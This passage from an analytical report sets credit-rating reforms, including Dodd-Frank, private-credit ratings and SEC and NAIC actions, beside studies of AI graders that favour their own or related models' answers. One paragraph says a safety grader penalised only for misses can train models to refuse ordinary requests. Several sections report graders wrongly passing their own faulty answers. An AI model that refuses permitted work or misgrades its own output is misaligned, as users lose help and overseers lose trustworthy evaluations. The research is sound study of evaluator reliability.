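| Shares | −2.46% | −1.25% |

Comparing industries gives the best evidence that the agencies were being defensive. Ratings fell where Fitch was weak and Moody's and S&P had the most profit to protect. In the quarter of industries with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a junk rating rose 2.27 times and the odds of a false warning about eightfold. Ratings in the other industries did not change significantly. If the law had corrected inflated ratings, they should have fallen most where Fitch was strong, because inflation was worst there.

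The study has two weaknesses that matter for its conclusion. First, the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Few junk bonds default within a year, so "false warning" and "junk rating" describe nearly the same event, yet the estimates for the two are far apart. Second, no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, either before or after the Act. The data could therefore show whether caution led to more false warnings, but not whether it led to fewer missed defaults. The study also didn't cover structured finance, where the worst failures had occurred.

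*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, also measured how prices respond to rating changes, but found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, except for highly complex assets. These conflicting results leave the law's average effect uncertain. The exception is easier to believe because it fits Skreta and Veldkamp's prediction that shopping for ratings inflates them most for complex assets.

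Companies also responded to the stricter climate. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones and found that the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less after Dodd-Frank. This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because the recovery affected both groups. The result suggests that graded parties will give up useful activity to avoid a worse grade.

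The cutoff formula also applies to an AI grader that checks safety. If its developers penalise it only for missing harmful answers, it can meet their standard by flagging harmless ones too, and a model trained on its verdicts may learn to refuse ordinary requests. Developers who want an accurate grader have to penalise both kinds of error.

### What disclosure gives to checkers and to issuers

The 2006 Act and Dodd-Frank also required agencies to publish their methods and figures on how their past ratings had performed. Disclosure was supposed to let investors and rival analysts find faults, and it gave SEC examiners a standard to apply. In 2013 the examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that all the large agencies and six smaller ones kept inadequate records of rating decisions (Carrier Management, 2013). In 2018 the examiners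 saw better procedures but again found agencies departing from their criteria (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus*, 2018).

These findings show that disclosure can expose the misuse of discretion. They are counts of agencies, not ratings, so they don't show how often an agency departed from its method or whether the rating rose as a result. Checking that an agency follows its method also doesn't test whether the method is sound. Even if S&P had applied its CDO model exactly before 2008, holders of AAA slices would still have lost about half their money.

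A second reform gave rival agencies the evidence behind a rating. Since 2010, SEC Rule 17g-5 has required an arranger to put everything it gives the hired agency on a protected website that other registered agencies can access. An agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them. The rule was meant to produce unsolicited ratings that would embarrass a lenient agency, but few appeared. Nobody pays for an unsolicited rating, and an agency that publishes a harsh one may offend a future client. A rival that works from the arranger's file will also repeat any errors in it, just as two AI graders will make the same errors if they rely on the same faulty reference answer.

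In the same year, the SEC removed an exemption that had let companies give agencies confidential information without publishing it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) describes a study of ratings from 2006 to 2014, which found that downgrades became more likely to follow earnings announcements after the change. Agencies had said that the change would make little difference to their access, but it seems to have made them rely more on public information, even as another reform spread private data among them. Other parts of Dodd-Frank took effect in the same period and could also have affected the timing of downgrades.

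Disclosure has a drawback that examiners don't measure. Issuers will certainly use a published method, and they have more reason to study it than outsiders do. In the earlier $1 billion example, every extra percentage point of AAA saved the arranger $150,000 a year. An outside analyst who found the same weakness would earn nothing from reporting it and could profit only by betting against the securities, so publishing a method does not guarantee that anyone will check it.

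The balance depends on what an agency discloses:

| What becomes public | Use to an outside checker | Use to an issuer |
|---|---|---|
| The method in words | Finds risks that the method ignores | Finds the same risks and adds them to the deal |
| Software that rates trial pools | Tests the method on doubtful deals | Adjusts a deal until it passes |
| The data and reasons behind each rating | Rates the deal again and compares | Learns the reasons, but already has the data |
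| Defaults among past ratings | Measures accuracy | Learns little about how to pass |

The first two kinds of disclosure help both issuers and checkers, but probably help issuers more. The last two mostly help checkers. An agency could therefore open its results to much wider inspection without making its method easier to game. But defaults take years to happen, and by then the issuer has sold the deal.

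The same division applies to AI graders. A developer that can run the grader can train against it, whereas a record of later failures in use mainly helps the people checking the grader. One difference is that publishing the graded answers usually means publishing the test questions too, and future models may train on them. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the questions and verdicts only to a few independent checkers whom the graded party didn't choose. Whether hidden or changing rubrics help is a separate question, which experiments can test more directly than the rating record can.

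It is still difficult to compare rating agencies' past performance in the United States. Sibthorpe wants the SEC to publish a single table of how often each agency's ratings have ended in default, as he says the UK, Canada, Australia and the EU already do. His employer might benefit from such a table, but it would also help anyone trying to find out whether two agencies' AAA ratings mean the same thing.

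### Changing who picks the rater

The Franken Amendment would have had a board, rather than the issuer, choose which agency gave a structured security its first rating. Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea and to set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary. The SEC requested comments in May 2011 and reported to Congress in December 2012, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. It never set up a system, and Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, blames this inaction for much of the weakness of the American reforms.

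Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would compete less on quality and that investors would mistake an assignment for a government endorsement. Bolton and colleagues' model supports the first objection. A board could address this objection by giving more work to accurate agencies, but accuracy is hard to judge because AAA securities almost never default in normal years.

The EU still let issuers choose their rating agencies but limited that choice. Since 2013, an issuer of a structured security has had to hire two agencies. For re-securitisations, which include CDOs made of mortgage securities, an agency can work for the same client for at most about four years before it must take a break. An agency that must leave anyway has less to gain from pleasing the client, and its successor will assess similar deals afresh.

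To compare these rules, suppose three agencies' models would allow AAA slices of 70, 74 and 78 percent for the same pool, and no agency changes its standards to win business.

| Rule | AAA share, on average |
|---|---|
| Issuer picks one agency | 78% |
| Issuer alternates between its two favourites | 76% |
| Issuer picks two, and the stricter rating counts | 74% |
| A board picks one at random | 74% |
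| A board picks two at random, and the stricter rating counts | 71.3% |

Rotation helps least here because the issuer can still choose the next most lenient agency. Two ratings do as well as random assignment only if the second agency judges independently, and before 2008 it often did not. Griffin and colleagues found that Moody's and S&P adjusted their ratings towards each other. This would move the third row back towards 78 percent. In the example, random assignment also prevents an arranger from building the deal around one agency's model, because the arranger does not know which agency it will get. It can still exploit a fault that all the models share.

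None of this shows that the European rules worked. Bush considers them more effective than the American reforms and wants rotation extended to all structured securities. But banks have issued few re-securitisations since the crisis, so the rotation rule applies to a market that had mostly disappeared. There is also no track record by which to judge assignment.

### Taking ratings out of regulation

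Section 939A of Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. If regulation had created artificial demand for ratings, that demand should then have fallen.

Huang, Svec and Wu (2019), in *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information Environment*, found that after Dodd-Frank, companies became less likely to buy a third rating, usually from Fitch, and the third ratings they did buy had a much weaker effect on the market. This is some evidence that third ratings had been valuable partly because of the rules that relied on them. If a rule uses the middle of three ratings, a company with one investment-grade and one junk rating can escape junk status by getting a third rating that is investment-grade. Without the rule, the third rating loses that value. However, the agencies became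 easier to sue at the same time, which could also have changed what a third rating was worth.

Ratings kept much of their power because other institutions continued to use them. Sibthorpe reports that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only the three old agencies' ratings in several programmes. When the Federal Reserve began supporting corporate bonds during the pandemic, it too accepted only those agencies' ratings at first. Regulators and investors can remove ratings from their rules only if they have another way to judge risk, and ratings are usually cheaper.

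Insurance was the largest gap. States regulate American insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Their rules still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond or loan. An unrated loan falls into the worst category, so an insurer has a strong reason to get a rating even if it has studied the borrower closely and no one else will see the rating.

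### The dispute over private credit ratings

Private credit consists mainly of loans that investment funds and insurers make to companies without a bank or a public bond issue. Borrowers often want confidentiality, and the ratings of these loans usually go only to the borrower and a few investors. Most of the reporting on this market comes from the Financial Times, including a set of articles that Scope Ratings (2026) sent to the EU's financial regulator. Scope is a rating agency and competes with some of the firms the articles criticise.

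The number of privately rated securities held by American insurers grew from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023. Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated about the same number throughout, so nearly all the growth went to smaller agencies. An NAIC report compared the private ratings with those from the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB−. The gap was 3 notches for the small agencies and 1.9 for the large ones.

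The report also examined 109 securities that the NAIC's office had rated before they received a private rating in 2023. The private rating was higher for 80 percent of them and lower for 4 percent. These securities can't show how private ratings compare in general, because an insurer pays for a second rating mainly when it expects a higher one.

In May 2025, Fitch published a report that used the NAIC's figures to question the quality of smaller agencies' ratings. KBRA accused Fitch of using "statistically unsound" research to gain market share. The NAIC had withdrawn its report earlier that month for "further editorial work", and no revised version had appeared by late October. All three organizations have something to gain in this dispute, because Fitch and KBRA compete for rating business and the NAIC's office charges a fee for the assessments that served as the benchmark.

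It is also unclear from the averages whether the small agencies were lenient or the NAIC's office was harsh. Shopping among honest agencies could explain some of the gap. If an insurer picks the highest of three unbiased ratings, that rating will be too high on average by 0.85 times the standard deviation of the agencies' errors. To produce a gap of 2.74 notches by shopping alone, the standard deviation would have to be about 3.2 notches, so agencies would routinely give the same loan very different grades. They do sometimes disagree by that much. A person at one agency told the Financial Times that it typically gave CCC+ to B− to businesses that had received BB from Egan-Jones or HR Ratings, a difference of four or five notches. But that person worked for a competitor, and routine disagreement on that scale seems less likely than a mixture of shopping, leniency and a strict benchmark.

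Other evidence suggests that ratings are inflated but doesn't establish by how much. The Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies might face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings. In June 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reported on a study which concluded that private-credit ratings systematically understate risk. KBRA, by contrast, argues in *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) that its private and public ratings are about equally stable, scoring 96.1 and 96 percent on its own measure. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because an inflated rating stays stable if nobody revises it.

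Egan-Jones attracts the most criticism. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the firm had about 25 analysts in 2025 and issued over 3,200 private ratings. That is about 128 ratings per analyst, or one every two working days. Egan-Jones told the Financial Times that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new deal. Both figures can be true if analysts work on several deals at once. The firm also says that its private ratings have had far fewer defaults than the ratings implied, and that its public ratings in 2024 were on average within 0.19 notches of another major agency's. The second comparison doesn't answer doubts about the private ratings, because it covers only public ones, which outsiders can check.

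Egan-Jones also argues that its independence is ensured because investors, not issuers, pay for most of its ratings. The insurance rules undermine this argument because they let an insurer hold less capital against a loan with a higher rating. An insurer normally wants to know a loan's true risk, but under these rules it can want an inflated rating as much as the issuer does. The original diagnosis, which blamed the conflict on issuers paying for ratings, was therefore too narrow. The conflict arises whenever the party that chooses the rater benefits from a high grade. A company that buys an evaluation of its AI model to satisfy a regulator would have the same conflict, whether it built the model or only uses it.

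The NAIC's policy treats a given grade as equivalent whichever approved agency issued it, which makes it easier to shop for a favourable rating. A system of licensed AI verifiers would have the same weakness if it accepted every licence holder's verdict equally. Private ratings add another problem. Agencies publish their methods, so borrowers and insurers can design loans to suit them, but outsiders can't see the individual ratings and compare them with how the loans performed.

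### How regulators have responded since 2025

On March 23, 2026, the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the 10 percent rule, one of two decisions it made about the firm that day. One insurance company had asked for so many ratings near the end of 2025 that Egan-Jones expected to exceed the limit. The SEC pointed out that Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007 and had settled a case in 2022 over breaking it, without admitting or denying the findings. It added that keeping ratings secret could make undue influence more likely, because other market participants can't see them and raise concerns.

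The second decision concerned the firm's application to rate asset-backed and government securities. In its *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the money and management to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", and cited findings from earlier examinations. It turned the application down on August 12. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to resolve any concerns and that the decision did not affect its existing registrations. These cover companies, insurers and financial institutions, so American insurers can keep using its ratings of company loans. Bermuda, a centre for reinsurance, had gone further in January by removing Egan-Jones from its list of recognised agencies.

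In April 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, asked how two kinds of unpublished rating work in its *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings*. A private rating goes to the client who ordered it, who may share it with no more than 150 people. EU rules don't cover it, and nobody may use it for regulatory purposes. A restricted subscription rating goes to selected subscribers with a financial interest in the deal. They use it for regulatory purposes, even though EU law says that ratings for regulatory use should be public or open to subscribers without selection. ESMA also asked whether issuers seek several restricted ratings for the same deal, which anyone trying to detect ratings shopping would need to know.

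Most replies defended confidentiality. MFA, an association of fund managers, told ESMA that investors use private ratings to supplement their own analysis, not to replace it. The Loan Market Association and the Private Placement Investors Association said that unpublished ratings meet a legitimate need but would benefit from clearer rules (LMA, 2026). KBRA's chief rating officer was willing to accept full regulation of private ratings, which could reduce KBRA's secrecy but might hurt weaker competitors more.

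British regulators already limit how much insurers can depend on private ratings. Gareth Truran of the Bank of England said in April 2026 that such ratings may inform an insurer's own assessment but cannot replace it. The insurer must show that its internal rating falls within the range a recognised agency could reasonably have given. This gives insurers less reason to look for a generous agency, although they could still choose a rating at the top of the range.

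American insurance regulators moved in the same direction in September 2026. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. The NAIC was also defending its supervision of private credit against criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren (*Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, Claims Journal, 2026).

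Meanwhile, the capital rules continue to shape new products. Instead of buying a share of a private credit fund directly, an insurer can use a "rated note feeder", a company that sells the insurer rated debt and invests the money in the fund. The underlying loans are the same, but the insurer needs less capital. *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, October 2026) reported a warning from Moody's that the credit risk in these structures is untested. Moody's has its own position to protect in this market, but the concern does not depend on its motives. Investors won't know how much protection the structure adds until the underlying loans have been through a serious downturn.

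## Experiments on whether AI graders favour themselves and their relatives

When a rating agency inflates a grade, it is usually to keep a client. AI graders have no clients, but researchers have reported for several years that they favour their own answers. Zheng and co-authors described this tendency in 2023, in the work that introduced AI models as judges of other models. In 2024, Panickssery and co-authors found in experiments on news summaries that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text.

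A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. For example, if a model gets 90 percent of questions right and a rival gets 60 percent right, with independent mistakes, the first model alone is right on 36 percent of questions and the rival alone on 6 percent. If the first model is also a flawless, unbiased grader, it chooses its own answer in 36 of every 42 cases where exactly one answer is right, or about 86 percent of the time.

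### Cases where the grader's own answer is worse

Subtracting the deserved win rate from the actual one isn't enough, because two kinds of error can cancel. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer is better, u is the chance that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and m is the chance that it does so when that answer is better. With a = 0.8, u = 0.5 and m = 0.9, the bias is 0.10 − 0.08, or only 2 percentage points, even though the grader votes for its own answer in half the cases where that answer is worse. Later studies therefore concentrate on u.

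Measuring u requires knowing which answer is worse. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and programming exercises, all of which a program can mark. Eleven graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each comparison ran twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because graders often favour whichever comes first.

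Strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. On maths and factual questions, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to stick with their own wrong answers, although they made fewer mistakes.

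Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality. It defines bias as the grader's score for its own answer minus the gold judgment. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the study, they took the gold judgment from a majority vote of three models that were not otherwise in the test. This method removes differences in quality only as far as the three models can detect them. If all three miss a fault, the faulty answer counts as a good one.

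### Swapping in another model's mistake

A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it might vote for its own wrong answer no more often than for another model's. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues take a question on which the grader's answer loses to a reference answer, and record the probability that the grader votes for its own. They then replace the grader's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the reference, and record the probability that the grader votes for the replacement. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

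They applied this baseline to four earlier studies, with 37,448 queries in all. Only 51 percent of the earlier findings, each covering one grader on one dataset, remained statistically significant. On the news summaries that Panickssery and co-authors had used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. (The paper is also known for a figure of 89.6 percent, but its conference abstract and its full text define that figure differently.)

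The baseline also changes which models look worst, as the Qwen2.5 graders show on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions:

| Size of grader (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

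The smallest grader chooses almost at random, so it votes for its own answer about half the time even when that answer is worse. This makes it look the most biased on the uncorrected measure. Larger graders cast fewer wrong votes, but a larger share of those votes is true favouritism.

The other 49 percent of findings lost significance, but those graders may still have been unfair. Strong models make few mistakes, so some tests had very little data. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong maths answers by 9.4 points, but it had only 29 of them, and the result narrowly missed significance.

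A grader that favours itself only slightly can still be unsafe to use on its own work. In this rerun, which measured vote probabilities instead of counting verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers 54 percent of the vote. Favouritism accounted for 20 points of that, and the model would have given the other 34 to another model's wrong answer. A developer who relied on the verdict would have been misled either way, so how often models make the same mistakes matters as much as whether they favour themselves.

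### Grading one criterion at a time

A rubric could reduce self-preference, since the grader answers narrow yes-or-no questions and never sees a rival answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 graders. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" in a set of writing instructions, or whether a piece of code passes a given test. Their measure looks only at criteria that an answer failed:

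ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A grader that passes 12 percent of its own failures and 8 percent of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, while one that is equally lenient to every model has a ratio of 1.

On the writing instructions, 11 of the 12 graders had ratios above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On code, eight were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. That ratio is large partly because GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the code tests correctly and so seldom passed other models' failures, which makes the denominator small. For example, if it passed 0.5 percent of those failures and 10 percent of its own, the ratio would be 20 even though it caught 90 percent of its own failures.

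GPT-5's failures might also be subtler than weaker models' failures, and so harder for any grader to catch. To check, Pombal and colleagues sorted the answers by how often the 12 graders judged them correctly, and recalculated the ratios within groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed at about 14 for the two hardest groups. But the ratio for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 for the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no bias. Even for GPT-5, the check doesn't rule out another explanation, because the answers that are hard for GPT-5 to judge may not be the ones that are hard for graders in general. A model that misreads a programming problem will write the wrong code and then, misreading the problem again, judge that the code passes.

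Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, the medical test described earlier, with the majority vote of five graders from different families as the reference. They compared each grader's scores with the reference and subtracted the grader's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama models graded their own failures more harshly than other models' failures. GPT-5 already led by about 8 points, so its bonus wouldn't have changed the winner. The next three models were only 2 to 3 points apart, so a similar bonus could have reordered them.

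Another HealthBench comparison, similar to Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, used only criteria that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed according to the reference. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to wrongly pass its own response as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 1.3 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as gpt-oss-120B's. GPT-5 therefore seems to favour itself, though far less than the ratio of 20 suggests.

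Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which describe a fault and take points away, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was comparatively weak on criteria that checked whether the answer followed instructions.

### Eight models ranking the same medical answers

Another way to control for answer quality is to have different graders rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 questions from practising physicians to eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The bias for an answer is its average rank from the other seven models minus its rank from the model that wrote it. If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second,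 the bias is 2 places.

All eight graders favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and the smallest Qwen model had the lowest, at 0.32. In simulated conversations with patients, the average bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on conversation length. Removing the five grading criteria on a sample of 100 questions made no real difference.

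Other measures applied to the same data would have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra marked harshly in general and ranked its own answer above 94 percent of its rivals' answers, yet it would have looked modest on raw scores, because it gave its own answers 0.75 points less than outsiders did on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above its rivals 99 percent of the time, largely because outsiders also judged its answers the best.

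Even the rank measure limits how much bias a grader can show, because no grader can place itself above first. Outsiders placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias of 0.97 places was nearly the largest possible. They placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers between fourth and fifth, so it could have shown a much larger bias. The eight figures are therefore a poor guide to which grader is most biased.

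The design also can't show which grader is right. A grader that puts great weight on completeness will write complete answers and rank them highly, and physicians might agree with those rankings. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physician review that could settle this.

### Favouring relatives

Developers usually avoid letting a model grade itself, but they may still use a grader from the same family. Family preference is hard to measure when graders choose between two answers, because each comparison gives one vote and strong families get more votes from all graders.

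Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four older families of open models. A grader from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No grader judged its own answers. The usual measure takes the support a grader gives its own family and subtracts the support it gives the others. Awuni and colleagues instead compare graders on the same family's answers:

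| Family | Votes from its own family's grader | Votes from the other three graders | Difference (points) | Usual measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi graders each added 7.6 points to their relatives' share of the vote. The usual measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality, so it mostly measured quality. (Differences may not match exactly because of rounding.)

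The average lift was 6.7 points, and it barely changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, style and quality. It also did not shrink when they added the verdicts of two human annotators, although the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. The true effect may be larger, because in 55 percent of comparisons the grader changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Those comparisons count as ties, which hides any family preference in them.

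### Preference leakage

A grader can also favour a model from a different family if that model learned from the grader's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, reproduced the process in three steps:

1. A "teacher" model, such as GPT-4o, writes answers to 30,000 prompts.
2. A smaller "student" model trains on those answers and picks up the teacher's habits of style and format as well as its knowledge.
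3. The teacher, or a relative of the teacher, grades the student against other models and scores it higher than an unrelated grader would.

Developers often use the best available model both to write training data and to grade the model trained on it. The trained model can therefore end up suiting the grader without anyone intending it. In this case data passes from the grader to the model being graded, whereas with S&P's loan model it went from the banks to the agency grading their securities.

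Li and colleagues trained two student models, each on a different teacher's answers, and had both teachers compare the students. For each student, they took the win rate its own teacher gave it, subtracted the average of the two teachers' rates, and divided by that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' results. For example, if GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60 percent of comparisons and Gemini prefers that same student in 40 percent, the average is 50 percent and the result for that student is 20 percent.

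With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, 16.4 percent for Llama 3.3 and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues count the last pair as an exception to the bias, but GPT-4o and Llama may write alike and reward the same habits. Each would then favour both students, and the score can't detect a preference that the two graders share.

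The score fell as the grader became a more distant relation of the teacher:

| Relation between grader and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone choosing an independent grader, because the grader's preferences passed through an intermediate model to the next student almost undiminished. A developer who buys training data may be unable to find out which models wrote it, or which models those had learned from. The score also rose steadily as the teacher's answers made up more of the training data, and there was no safe threshold.

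The effect depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. The score was only 5.2 percent when the student trained first on human-written answers and then on the teacher's choices between pairs of responses. The effect disappeared when the student only saw a few of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt.

### Removing style and adding labels

If graders favour their own work because of its style, the preference should disappear when there is no style to respond to. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lists of story ingredients instead of written stories. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then graded the 300 selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Although every selection drew on the same sentences, a simple classifier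 identified the model that made it 51 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance.

Seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of this difference reflected the quality of the selections, because Kimi K2.6, the grader with the largest gap, had made selections that nearly every other grader rated highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.18 on a seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two graders that barely distinguished between the selections, giving at least 81 percent of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

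When Chae and colleagues kept all ten graders and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was again not significant, but the individual effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least 0.41. Some graders may therefore have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

In a second experiment, each grader scored pairs of selections that it had previously rated about equally. Each selection was now labelled as "your own" or as coming from "another language model", and half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of who had made them. All ten graders shifted in this direction. On written research proposals, a similar label raised the overall score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, although it lowered the score for feasibility.

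Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they put each model's name beside its answer on 200 of their medical questions. Self-preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, or by about 8 percent. The difference in labels may explain this, because a grader shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to know that the name is its own, whereas a grader told that an answer is "your own" doesn't need to recognise a name. Seeing eight names in a row may also have alerted the graders that someone was testing their fairness. Neither study tested these explanations. Together the studies suggest that self-preference doesn't need a label, but that an explicit label can produce it where it was absent. Whether disguising authorship would reduce self-preference is a separate question, because a grader can respond to style even without a name.

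### Recognition, familiarity and shared training data

Researchers have proposed that graders favour their own text because they recognise it. The best evidence comes from Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine graders whether they had written each piece of code. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 when graders claimed their own code as theirs and 0.72 when they did not. But the direction of cause is unclear, because a model may be more likely to claim an answer it already thinks is good.

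Preference leakage is harder to explain by recognition. Li and colleagues' graders favoured their students' answers even though they could identify them no better than by guessing. A small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82 percent of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher, and those traces affected the grader's verdict.

Graders may favour their relatives' text because it is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or part of a word, and some studies have found that graders favour text that is predictable to them. In Awuni and colleagues' data, relatives' text was about twice as predictable to graders, per unit of text, as other families' text. Adding predictability to the statistical model cut the coefficient for family preference by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues warn that this correlation doesn't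 show that predictability causes 61 percent of the preference, since good text may also be predictable. Pombal and colleagues' results are mixed. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was still 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for medical answers.

Chae and colleagues argue that their blind test is evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model should find its own selection of sentences familiar. That seems too strong. The models chose the sentences but did not write them, so the wording was no more predictable to one grader than to any other reader of the list. Their result fits the view that graders respond to how a text is written.

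The case for shared training data is stronger because Li and colleagues varied the data themselves. Students that differed only in which teacher wrote their training answers got different scores from the same grader. This explanation is compatible with familiarity, because training on a teacher's answers is one way a student acquires a style familiar to the grader. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the format lowered the score nearly as much, and changing individual words lowered it less. Between half and two-thirds of the leakage remained after each rewrite, so either the rewriting left traces of the style or the students had also learned their teachers' standards for what a good answer contains.

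### How large the effect is

Several of these results can be converted to the same unit, the extra share of head-to-head comparisons that an answer wins because of who grades it. Moving up one place in a ranking of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, or 14 percentage points. The leakage score adds the favouritism of two opposing graders, so half of it is roughly the advantage an answer gains compared with being graded by a neutral grader.

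| Answer that the grader favours | Source | Extra wins (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, on medical questions | Ansari and colleagues | 17 |
| Its own, in medical conversations | Ansari and colleagues | 8 |
| A relative's | Awuni and colleagues | 7 |
| One by a student trained on its answers | Li and colleagues | 12 |
| One by a student trained on a close relative's answers | Li and colleagues | 4 |

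The studies used different tasks and different generations of models, so they can be compared only roughly. They suggest that graders favour their own answers by perhaps 5 to 20 points when ranking or comparing written text, and their relatives' answers by less than 10. When graders mark against a rubric, the advantage is more typically a few points out of 100. Such advantages can change the order of models that are close in quality, but they can't make a weak model rank first. The smallest Qwen grader in the medical study favoured its own answers but still ranked them below its rivals' in four out of five comparisons.

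The studies disagree most about which graders are biased. Llama models showed no self-preference on HealthBench, yet Llama 3.3 70B had one of the largest excesses under Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, 23 points on factual questions. OpenAI's recent models stand out in both medical studies, while its older ones marked down their own news summaries. Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues both find more self-preference in stronger models, but in the medical rankings self-preference did not follow answer quality. A developer therefore can't correct a grader's scores by subtracting a published estimate of its bias, because the correction for one task may have the wrong sign on another.

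## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Even a grader that favours no particular model will pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself. How often this happens depends on how much different models' errors overlap, which researchers can measure by giving many models the same questions.

### Measuring the overlap

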